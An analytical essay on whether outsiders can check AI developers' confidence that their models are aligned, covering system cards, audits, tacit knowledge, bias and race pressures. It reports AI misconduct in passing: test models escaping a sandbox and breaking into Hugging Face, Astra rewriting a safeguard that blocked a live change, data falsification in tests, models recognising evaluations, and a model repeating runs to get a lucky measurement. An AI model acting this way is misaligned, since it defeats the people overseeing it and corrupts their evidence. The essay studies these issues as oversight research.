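# Developers' private confidence in AI alignment and what outsiders can check

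## What is the difference between a developer's confidence and a claim others can check?

An AI model is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching or testing it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test for alignment before releasing a model and then publish their conclusions, but most of the evidence stays inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether such safety claims are accurate, and propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check them. A developer may well be right about its own model without anyone outside being able to confirm it, and regulators, competitors and the public all have decisions that depend on whether they can.

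OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a useful example. In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the company described it as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it OpenAI's "most aligned model ever" in a television interview, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Trust was already a concern because the public had learned in July that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the launch, OpenAI research executive Amelia Glaese told reporters that people have to be able to trust models more as the models do more on their own, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

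Suppose that a regulator, a rival and a citizen each ask what they could test.

The regulator would probably start with the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work with AI and had an automated monitor grade the responses. The monitor raised 34 flags for serious misalignment against Astra and 73 against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These exact numbers are useful, but the regulator cannot repeat the test unless OpenAI hands over the tasks, the monitor and the grades.

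The rival can buy access to Astra and has the staff to test it well. But it would be testing the product on sale, with its safeguards in place, and would learn little about how OpenAI trained the model. The citizen can chat with Astra and read the system card, but otherwise has to rely on what Altman says.

OpenAI's alignment tests mostly compare Astra with OpenAI's own earlier models. They are relevant to the narrower claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they provide little evidence for the "in the world" part of the slogan. Anthropic had claimed in June that its Claude Mythos 5 showed "more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Both companies' claims may have been true when they made them, since Astra came out later. To rank the two models, an outsider would need results from the same test on both, run by someone with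 no stake in the outcome.

### Three terms and four situations

Alignment, in the sense above, is a property of a model, though the glossary of Brundage and colleagues uses the word for the effort to produce that property. The property is hard to check for two reasons. First, it depends on somebody's intentions, so a tester has to know what they were. A published standard helps, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, which it reorganised in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The second and harder problem is that alignment covers behaviour nobody observes, while a test yields only observed behaviour, so somebody has to extrapolate. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its system card to make this point, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

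Private confidence is a developer's own belief that its model is aligned, whatever the grounds. Those grounds may be excellent, since staff have watched the model train, read its failures and seen how it behaves in their own offices. Confidence can also change quickly. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It gave its reasons in a risk report, a longer document in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is acceptable, often with passages redacted. That report, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), also discussed a model the public could not use. The revised estimate seems honest, but it is still a belief,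 and a reader who distrusted the earlier estimate has no obvious reason to trust the new one.

A checkable claim is one that an outsider can test without relying on the developer's word. The idea owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defines "verifiable claims" as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear. That definition is a little looser, since a claim could meet it even if all the evidence were in the developer's own files. The paper's examples range from a promise to follow specified rules for handling data to a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken the second promise.

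Precise claims are easier to check, but they cover less. In one of OpenAI's tests, a safety filter refused to let the model take an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Anyone with the same tasks could rerun the test. But the result concerns one filter in one coding tool, and a model could pass while being badly misaligned elsewhere. People care about broader claims, and much of the difficulty lies in arguing for those from the narrow ones they can check. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power make this argument explicit by breaking the main claim into smaller ones and writing down how each piece of evidence supports its claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI.

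Put the state of the model together with the state of the developer's knowledge and there are four situations to keep apart:

1. **Aligned and demonstrable.** The model is aligned and the developer can give outsiders evidence that they can test for themselves.
2. **Aligned but not demonstrable.** The developer is right, perhaps for good reasons, and has nothing to show that would move a doubter.
3. **Misaligned but believed aligned.** The developer is sincere and wrong, because its tests missed something.
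4. **Misaligned and known to be so.** The developer can repair the model, hold it back, disclose the problem or keep quiet about it.

Real models are messier than this simplified case. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra met a safeguard that blocked a change to live software, rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception, and tried to push the change through. OpenAI reports this in the same document that rates Astra its best-aligned model. But the simplified case is enough to show the problem. To an outsider, a developer with an aligned model it cannot demonstrate looks just like a developer that is sincerely mistaken, because both are confident and neither offers anything outsiders can test. Worse, the two cases also look the same to the developer, since in both it believes its model is aligned.

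Being unable to demonstrate alignment also costs a careful developer money. Brundage and colleagues point out that responsible companies spend more on safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar claims without spending as much. If buyers cannot tell these companies apart, the market will not reward the extra spending.

### What an announcement is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on how far a piece of evidence $E$ should move someone:

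$$P(\text{aligned}\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \text{aligned})\,P(\text{aligned})}{P(E\mid \text{aligned})\,P(\text{aligned})+P(E\mid \text{misaligned})\,P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Suppose an outsider thinks a model is 50% likely to be aligned, and developers announce confidence in 95% of the cases where the model is aligned and 90% of the cases where it is misaligned. (These figures are for illustration; nobody has measured the real ones.) After hearing an announcement, the outsider should raise that probability only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. If instead there is a test that 95% of aligned models and only 10% of misaligned ones pass, a pass should raise the probability from 50% to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%.

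The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is about 1.06 for the announcement (0.95 to 0.90) and 9.5 for the test. Aligned models are equally likely to produce the good news in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often misaligned models produce it.

The 90% need not mean that developers are lying. Suppose every developer is scrupulously honest and announces confidence only when it has it. If developers miss misalignment in 75% of the cases where it exists, they will sincerely announce confidence in those cases, and an announcement will raise an outsider's confidence that a model is aligned only from 50% to about 56%. Honesty alone therefore makes an announcement only weak evidence. Skill at catching misalignment would make it stronger. An announcement from an honest developer that caught nine in ten misaligned models would be exactly as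 strong a signal as the test. This is the best argument for the view that developers know their own models best, and that view may be right about some developers. But outsiders have only the developer's word for its honesty and its catch rate.

A developer's silence is more informative than an announcement here. A developer announces nothing in 5% of aligned cases and 10% of misaligned ones, so silence should lower an outsider's probability that the AI is aligned from 50% to 33%.

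A test can be as uninformative as an announcement if misaligned models pass it easily. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator (an outside body that tests a model or reviews a developer's claims), examined Astra before release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because it had only three days and Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. If a misaligned model would also behave well when it recognised a test, good results are weaker evidence of alignment.

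### What a regulator, a rival and the public need

The same 90% can be plenty for one audience and useless to another.

A regulator must be able to defend its decisions to a court, a legislature or the company that loses. Even a well-calibrated hunch isn't enough for that, so the regulator needs a standard, a test and a result that another official could retrace. Brundage and colleagues imagine a regulator investigating a driverless car crash, who asks whether the records let anyone trace the steps that led to it, and what standard the manufacturer's safety claims should be held to.

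The rival's question, in the same list, is whether competitors will follow best practice or cut corners to get ahead. The rival needs stronger assurance than the regulator does, because a company that slows down on a competitor's false assurances loses ground, and the competitor may profit from misleading it. Suppose the rival wants 99% confidence. The test described above gets it to 90%, and a second test of the same quality gets it to 98.9% if the two are independent. Independence is hard to achieve, though, and if a model can detect both tests in the same way, the second adds little. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase "treaty-grade verification" for confidence that holds even on the assumption that the other side will take every opportunity to deceive. They sort audits into four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible.

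Most members of the public will never run a test or open a system card, so they need a reason to trust whoever checks. Brundage and colleagues (2026) compare them to airline passengers, who rely on the laws, norms and institutions around the manufacturer rather than on its publicity about safety. Polling they cite suggests that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by government.

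### Access and skill

How much outsiders can find out about a model depends heavily on the access its developer gives them. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and most leading developers keep these secret. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual distinction between types of access. With black-box access, a tester can only query the model and study its outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs, and can retrain it to look for dormant harmful abilities. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper adds a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests.

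They argue that black-box testing alone is weak. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the tester has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault.

Others put more weight on what querying can do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and keeps working when the developer changes the design. Access to a model's internals also does not guarantee a better result. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools to find them. The investigator succeeded most often with black-box tools in which a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts. This does not refute Casper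 and colleagues, since planted behaviours may be easier to draw out in conversation than those a model picks up by accident in training. But it suggests that access only limits what an audit can find, and that current tools for reading a model's internals often find much less than that access allows.

What outsiders can check also depends on how much time and background information they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, limited information that they frequently cannot verify, and a few days to work when they would benefit from weeks.

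How checkable a claim is depends on the checker's access and skill. A specialist who could settle a claim in a month with the model's weights may be unable to settle it in three days with a chat window, and most citizens may be unable to settle it under any conditions. For example, Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This let Apollo count how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test. Apollo wanted to know whether the rate had gone up since GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no access to Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

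## Can the grounds for a developer's confidence be passed on?

More time and access would have helped Apollo test Astra, but Apollo would still have lacked some of what OpenAI's staff had to go on. A developer's confidence in its model usually rests on several kinds of grounds, some much easier to share than others.

Some grounds for a developer's confidence are evidence that it could share but keeps secret, such as test logs, transcripts of failures and details of how it trained the model. It may have good reasons for this, like protecting users' privacy or keeping the tests out of future training data. Outsiders could still examine the evidence if the developer gave them access, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

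Other grounds for confidence are skill and familiarity. A researcher who has read thousands of a model's transcripts may notice that something is off before they can say what. An outsider doesn't gain that ability by receiving the same transcripts, and can probably only develop it by spending time with the model and with people who know it well.

A developer's confidence also depends on judgement about what ambiguous results mean. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 tests and, in many of the others, writes that it may be in a test. Two experts with the same files and experience could disagree about whether to release it, and more access would not settle the disagreement. It would help more if each wrote down their reasoning and what would change their mind, so that others could find the step where their reasoning differs.

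When a developer says its confidence rests on knowledge that is hard to put into words, outsiders need to know whether that is true or whether the developer is withholding files.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Philosophers and sociologists call skill of this sort tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, developed the idea in the 1950s and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people can know more than they can tell. Most people can recognize a friend's face but can't explain how. They can also ride a bicycle without knowing the physics, and Polanyi pointed out that learning the formula for steering out of a fall would not keep a beginner upright. He thought that science depends on skills like these, and that students learn them as apprentices do, by watching and copying someone who has them. They may even pick up rules that the teacher follows unknowingly.

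The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited and phoned people with a working laser, or had staff or students who had worked in those people's laboratory. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details, but had never built a laser, failed.

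Part of the trouble was ordinary secrecy. Some scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing the visitor wouldn't think to ask about the important things. But the builders also often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Yet a third laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes a detail that did matter but wasn't evident from the circuit diagram. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made one lead too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working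 laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

A researcher who has spent months with a model is in a similar position to the laser builders. The researcher may well know things about the model that no system card could convey, and may also be wrong about which observations matter. An outsider would learn more of what the researcher knows by working beside them for a few months than by reading a longer document. A company spokesperson who has had every briefing but has never worked with the model is a poor substitute for the researcher.

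The comparison has an important limit, though. A visitor who could never build a TEA laser can still see whether one works. Nobody can see alignment in this way, so people need the skill in question to judge the result as well as to produce it.

Collins (2001) studied a later case that is closer to the developer's. Russian physicists measured how little energy sapphire loses when it vibrates, some 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurements. Collins attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Russians had a sound result that their Western colleagues could not reproduce, much as a developer might have an aligned model but be unable to show that it is aligned.

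Some tacit knowledge can be put into words, since Collins's definition covers abilities that people *have not* described as well as those they cannot. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first say how. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and drew up a list of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the reverse of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and used it to train new staff. An AI developer could interview its most experienced researchers in the same way, and might be able to turn some of what they sense about a model into tests that anyone can run.

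### A staff survey as evidence

Anthropic has used its staff's judgement as formal evidence, though about a model's capabilities rather than its alignment. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, an ability that would have called for extra precautions under the company's safety policy. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

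The central question was whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by saying that the model would struggle with week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

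METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey as part of a wider review. The questionnaire was not public, but Anthropic shared it, and less than three weeks later METR sent back a list of disagreements. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes two main objections to the survey. First, the lowest answer anyone could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same 0 of 16 as sixteen who saw none, and Anthropic was using the result to help show that the risk was "very low". Second, METR had run trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these left it doubtful that people judge such effects accurately. (The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity ran from 30% to 700%.)

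METR's smaller objections were to the size of the sample, the wording and the follow-up. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the decision, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic had good reason to query contradictory answers, but it followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and some of the other eleven may have misread the question too. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up, though it had only summaries. It also learned that one of the five had never answered the question as intended. Anthropic could accurately have reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

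Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied heavily on outside evidence from its own tests and from months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any important field of research. The staff were probably right, but their survey provided little evidence of that.

Most of these problems would also affect a survey about alignment. Staff would still know which answer the company wanted, and a coarse scale would still hide serious doubts. But the outside evidence, which supported the conclusion despite these problems, would be weaker. If a model could do a researcher's job, some of its many users would probably notice, but a misaligned model might behave well for months.

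For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so with three months' work. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. It based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy and had talked to staff and watched how they worked with the model. Anthropic said the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make legible, because the model was so good at any task defined clearly enough to be a formal test. Instead, it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky speed measurement. The examples help a reader see what the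 staff had in mind, but Anthropic picked them partly because they were easy to share, so they are weak evidence of how often the model fails like this.

### Turning judgement into a safety case

Safety engineers in fields like aviation write safety cases, which set out a judgement as claims, arguments and evidence so that other people can challenge each part.

A developer might argue that its model won't secretly sabotage the developer's safety research because the model has no goal that would lead it to do so, and cite an audit that found no such goal. The audit supports this argument only if it would have found such a goal, and if the model isn't good enough at deception to fool the auditors. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, such as trials in which the auditors look for goals that colleagues have planted in a model.

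Anthropic included something similar in its risk report of February 2026. It listed the claims that its argument depended on, with examples of what would undermine each. Four of them, simplified, are:

| Claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic knows of no further dangerous goals in the model | A new audit with a serious finding |
| The audit would detect such goals | A study in which a comparable model gets past every method in the audit |
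| The tests would reveal a talent for deception | A new technique that more than halves a model's failure rate on a sabotage test |
| Many people can see what the model does | Sensitive work that fewer than 25 technical staff can properly observe |

A critic can now say which claim is weak and look for a study or technique that would refute it. Outsiders have begun to do this, as in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Splitting up the argument also shows how much it depends on every claim being true. If four independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%.

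The process still leaves much to judgement. Anthropic rates each of its protections as weak, moderate or strong. It rates the model's apparent lack of bad intentions as moderate protection against the model copying itself to an outside computer, but as strong protection against the model manipulating government decisions. It gives reasons for the difference, but another expert could accept all of them and still choose different ratings. Critics also can't challenge a claim that the author never thought to include. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody understands the full range of such risks well, and argues only that the dangers it lists, and similar ones, cover the vast majority.

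A safety case also has no obvious place for a hunch. This is mostly good when the hunch is that everything is fine. But if a researcher has a bad feeling about a model and no test result to support it, the warning may be left out of the final document.

### When is intuition reliable?

How much weight such a hunch should get depends on the conditions in which it was formed. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Klein studied experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions fast. They expected to disagree, but ended up agreeing that intuition is reliable under two conditions. The situation must contain dependable clues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't. How confident someone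 feels is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people with no skill in a task can feel just as sure.

AI researchers get excellent feedback on some things. If a model breaks a program or claims to have finished a job that it hasn't, they usually find out within the day, so their sense of its everyday faults is probably worth a lot. Rare faults are another matter. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 tasks. A researcher who reads 50 transcripts a day for six months will get through about 6,000, and the chance of seeing the fault even once is

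$$1-(1-0.00001)^{6000}\approx 0.06,$$

or 6%. If the model handles a million tasks a day, it will meanwhile go wrong about ten times a day. And if it misbehaves only when nobody is looking, reading more transcripts won't help at all.

Worse, feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a knack for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A developer could make a similar mistake by training a model until staff stop noticing problems. The training might remove all the problems or only those that staff can notice, and staff would feel more confident either way.

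Experts can also be good at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, can be very good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. A researcher could likewise know a model's usual behavior very well and have no special ability to tell whether it is hiding something.

This suggests giving an experienced researcher's alarm more weight than their reassurance. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice when a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and someone who knows how a model normally behaves is well placed to do that. But a lack of alarm is informative only if a hidden problem would have caused alarm.

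A developer could test its staff's intuition by giving them a set of models, some with hidden faults planted by colleagues, and recording their guesses before revealing the answers. Outsiders could then check the score without having the skill themselves, much as a visitor could see that a laser worked. As with AuditBench, though, staff who can spot planted faults might not be able to spot accidental ones.

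## Do commercial and race pressures distort what developers believe?

When the evidence leaves room for judgement, people's hopes can affect whether they conclude that a model is aligned. A developer earns money from a model only after releasing it, and every extra month of testing gives rivals time to catch up. Its staff therefore have commercial reasons to hope the model is aligned.

Commercial and race pressures could lead a developer astray in three ways. Staff might sincerely come to believe what suits the company. They might have doubts that never reach the people who decide on a release. Or executives might know about the doubts and sound more confident in public than they are. Only the first distorts confidence itself, and it is the hardest to detect from outside because the staff believe what they say.

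### Experiments on self-serving bias

The best-known experiments on this kind of wishful thinking use a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the plaintiff would get what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. The students didn't know the award, which was $30,560, and each privately guessed it before bargaining. In the original 1993 study, plaintiffs guessed $14,527 more than defendants on average (reviewed in McAdams 1998).

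For a second study, published in 1995, the researchers varied when students learned which side they were on. When students found out after reading the testimony, the two sides made similar guesses and 94% of pairs settled. When they found out beforehand, the two sides' guesses diverged and only 72% of pairs settled. Having a side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Like the students who found out beforehand, AI researchers always know which company they work for before they see a model's test results.

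Rewarding accuracy didn't remove the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, offered 98 business students money or points towards their grade for a guess close to the judge's award. In the control group, plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants. The other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, which cut the gap to $4,676 and raised the share of pairs that settled from 65% to 96%. The instructions also warned that awards are often worse than people expect, so some students may simply have adjusted their guesses. In earlier work by the same group, telling participants about the bias made no difference. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

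Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 listed findings that would undermine its own argument. Writing such a list may improve the developer's judgement even if no outsider reads it.

The size of the bias is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and again found that fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles in advance, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication a success, although their statistical analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect.

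Auditors are a closer match for AI developers than students are, since they are professionals with reputations to protect. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at a large US accounting firm five problems that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The company group also put more favorable values on the items in dispute, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effects are modest, but the roles were imaginary, and the auditors had good reason to be strict because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm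 that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

The same researchers then tested whether people can put a bias aside when they are paid to. Volunteers played the buyer and seller of a company, each advised by an agent. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents were therefore $4.2 million below the experts, but thought their role had lowered their valuation by only about $0.13 million. In a further experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

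Agents paid a flat fee were also biased towards their client, and linking agents' pay to the sale price made no significant difference to their private valuations. So a safety researcher who holds no shares in the developer may still be biased by being on its side. The bias can also outlast the job. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Glöckner and Engel found that people who had played a prosecutor or defense lawyer still made biased predictions of the verdict afterwards.

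In the earlier example, a bias like this would make the honest developer's announcement that its model is aligned only slightly less informative. That developer misses 10% of misaligned models, and its announcement raises an outsider's confidence from 50% to 90%. If bias made it more lenient in the same proportion as the auditors, it would miss about 14%, and its announcement would raise the outsider's confidence to 87%.

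Competition makes it worse. Suppose five developers each have a misaligned model, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the problem. The chance that at least one of them sincerely believes its model is aligned is

$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41,$$

or 41%. If each has a 14% chance of missing the problem, this rises to 53%. The developer that makes the mistake is also the one most likely to release its model first, and its rivals then have to decide whether to follow. A race can therefore put misplaced confidence in the lead even if no developer is biased.

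### Testing time and the race

Evidence from AI companies is much less direct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test the safety of new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had been able to take six months. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient testing, including automation. That may be true, since automated tests can run many checks in a week. A short test also need not distort a developer's beliefs, if the developer is less confident afterwards than it would be after a long one. The worry is that developers cut testing to meet a fixed release date and end up just as confident on less evidence.

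Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 described the pressure from inside. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced his resignation on September 8. In a thread on X, he wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

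Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. He said many of his former colleagues were terrified of what they were building but felt that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped.

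Both men describe people who are frightened and carry on anyway, which doesn't fit a simple story of wishful thinking. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone can have these fears about future AI and still be confident, rightly or wrongly, about the model on sale today.

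Self-serving bias may have more influence on the belief that a rival would do worse. This belief lets staff keep a well-paid job they find exciting while feeling responsible. Some of them may be right, but people at every company can believe this about the others, and they can't all be right.

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. This is direct testimony that public statements are more optimistic than private beliefs, though it comes from one person, who names nobody. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, notes that some critics suspect the opposite and dismiss the warnings as a way to generate excitement about AI, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider who wanted to correct for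 spin would have to work out whether a company was understating or exaggerating its fears.

A developer can also make its results look better than they are without saying anything false. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, gives an example. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test when it could reason step by step, and compared this with the scores of other models tested without step-by-step reasoning. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan doesn't think such exaggeration is always deliberate, and OpenAI did disclose how it had tested its own model. But a developer with dozens of alignment tests to choose from could exaggerate in the same way, and might come to believe the exaggeration itself.

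### The dismissals at OpenAI

Doubts do little good if staff are afraid to raise them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Kelvin Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that clear policies on handling sensitive information were violated, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

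In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had previously encouraged open disagreement and work with outside experts. They worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and no longer knew what could get them fired. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

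Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the relevant evidence is in OpenAI's files. OpenAI needs rules to protect sensitive information and may have had good grounds to enforce them. Neither account identifies a warning about a particular model that did not reach OpenAI's leaders. But even if the firings were justified, they could make other staff more cautious, because those staff will react to what they think happened. Outsiders would then learn less from a lack of complaints. There are signs that many staff spoke up before the firings, including a petition on the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

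### What the departures can't show

People who resign in protest are probably more pessimistic than those who stay, and people who leave contentedly seldom publish an essay about it. Benton was also moving to an organization whose work depends on the case for outside evaluation, so he had an interest in the argument too. Outsiders can tell from two resignations and three disputed dismissals that serious concern exists inside these companies, but not how common it is.

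Departures can also make a developer's remaining staff more confident overall, even if nobody changes their mind and there is no new evidence. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 safety researchers have serious doubts about its models, and ten of the doubters resign. The share with doubts falls from 30% to 22%.

No study has directly measured whether developers' staff are biased when they judge alignment. To test this, researchers could plant faults in some models, give staff at several companies the same transcripts, and tell half of them that the model is their own company's next release and the other half that it is a rival's. If staff missed more faults when they thought the model was their own company's, the difference would measure their self-serving bias.

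### Reasons for candor

Developers also have strong reasons to get alignment right. A developer that misjudges a model could lose its customers, face lawsuits or contribute to a disaster that harms its own staff. Students in the incentive experiments lost only a few dollars or points if they misjudged the lawsuit, so the results can't show whether people would stay as biased with as much at stake as a developer has. OpenAI has also been willing to delay a large financial gain. Altman said in September that it would not list its shares in 2026, and gave work on safety and alignment as a reason.

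Developers publish unflattering findings too. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had rewritten a safeguard that was blocking it, and Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment. Companies that could not see their models' faults would not have found these. But companies can publish only the faults that their staff recognize, and bias would lead staff to explain away the ambiguous cases. Fear of a public failure is also a weak check when a model behaves well for a long time before it does any harm, because the developer earns the revenue first.

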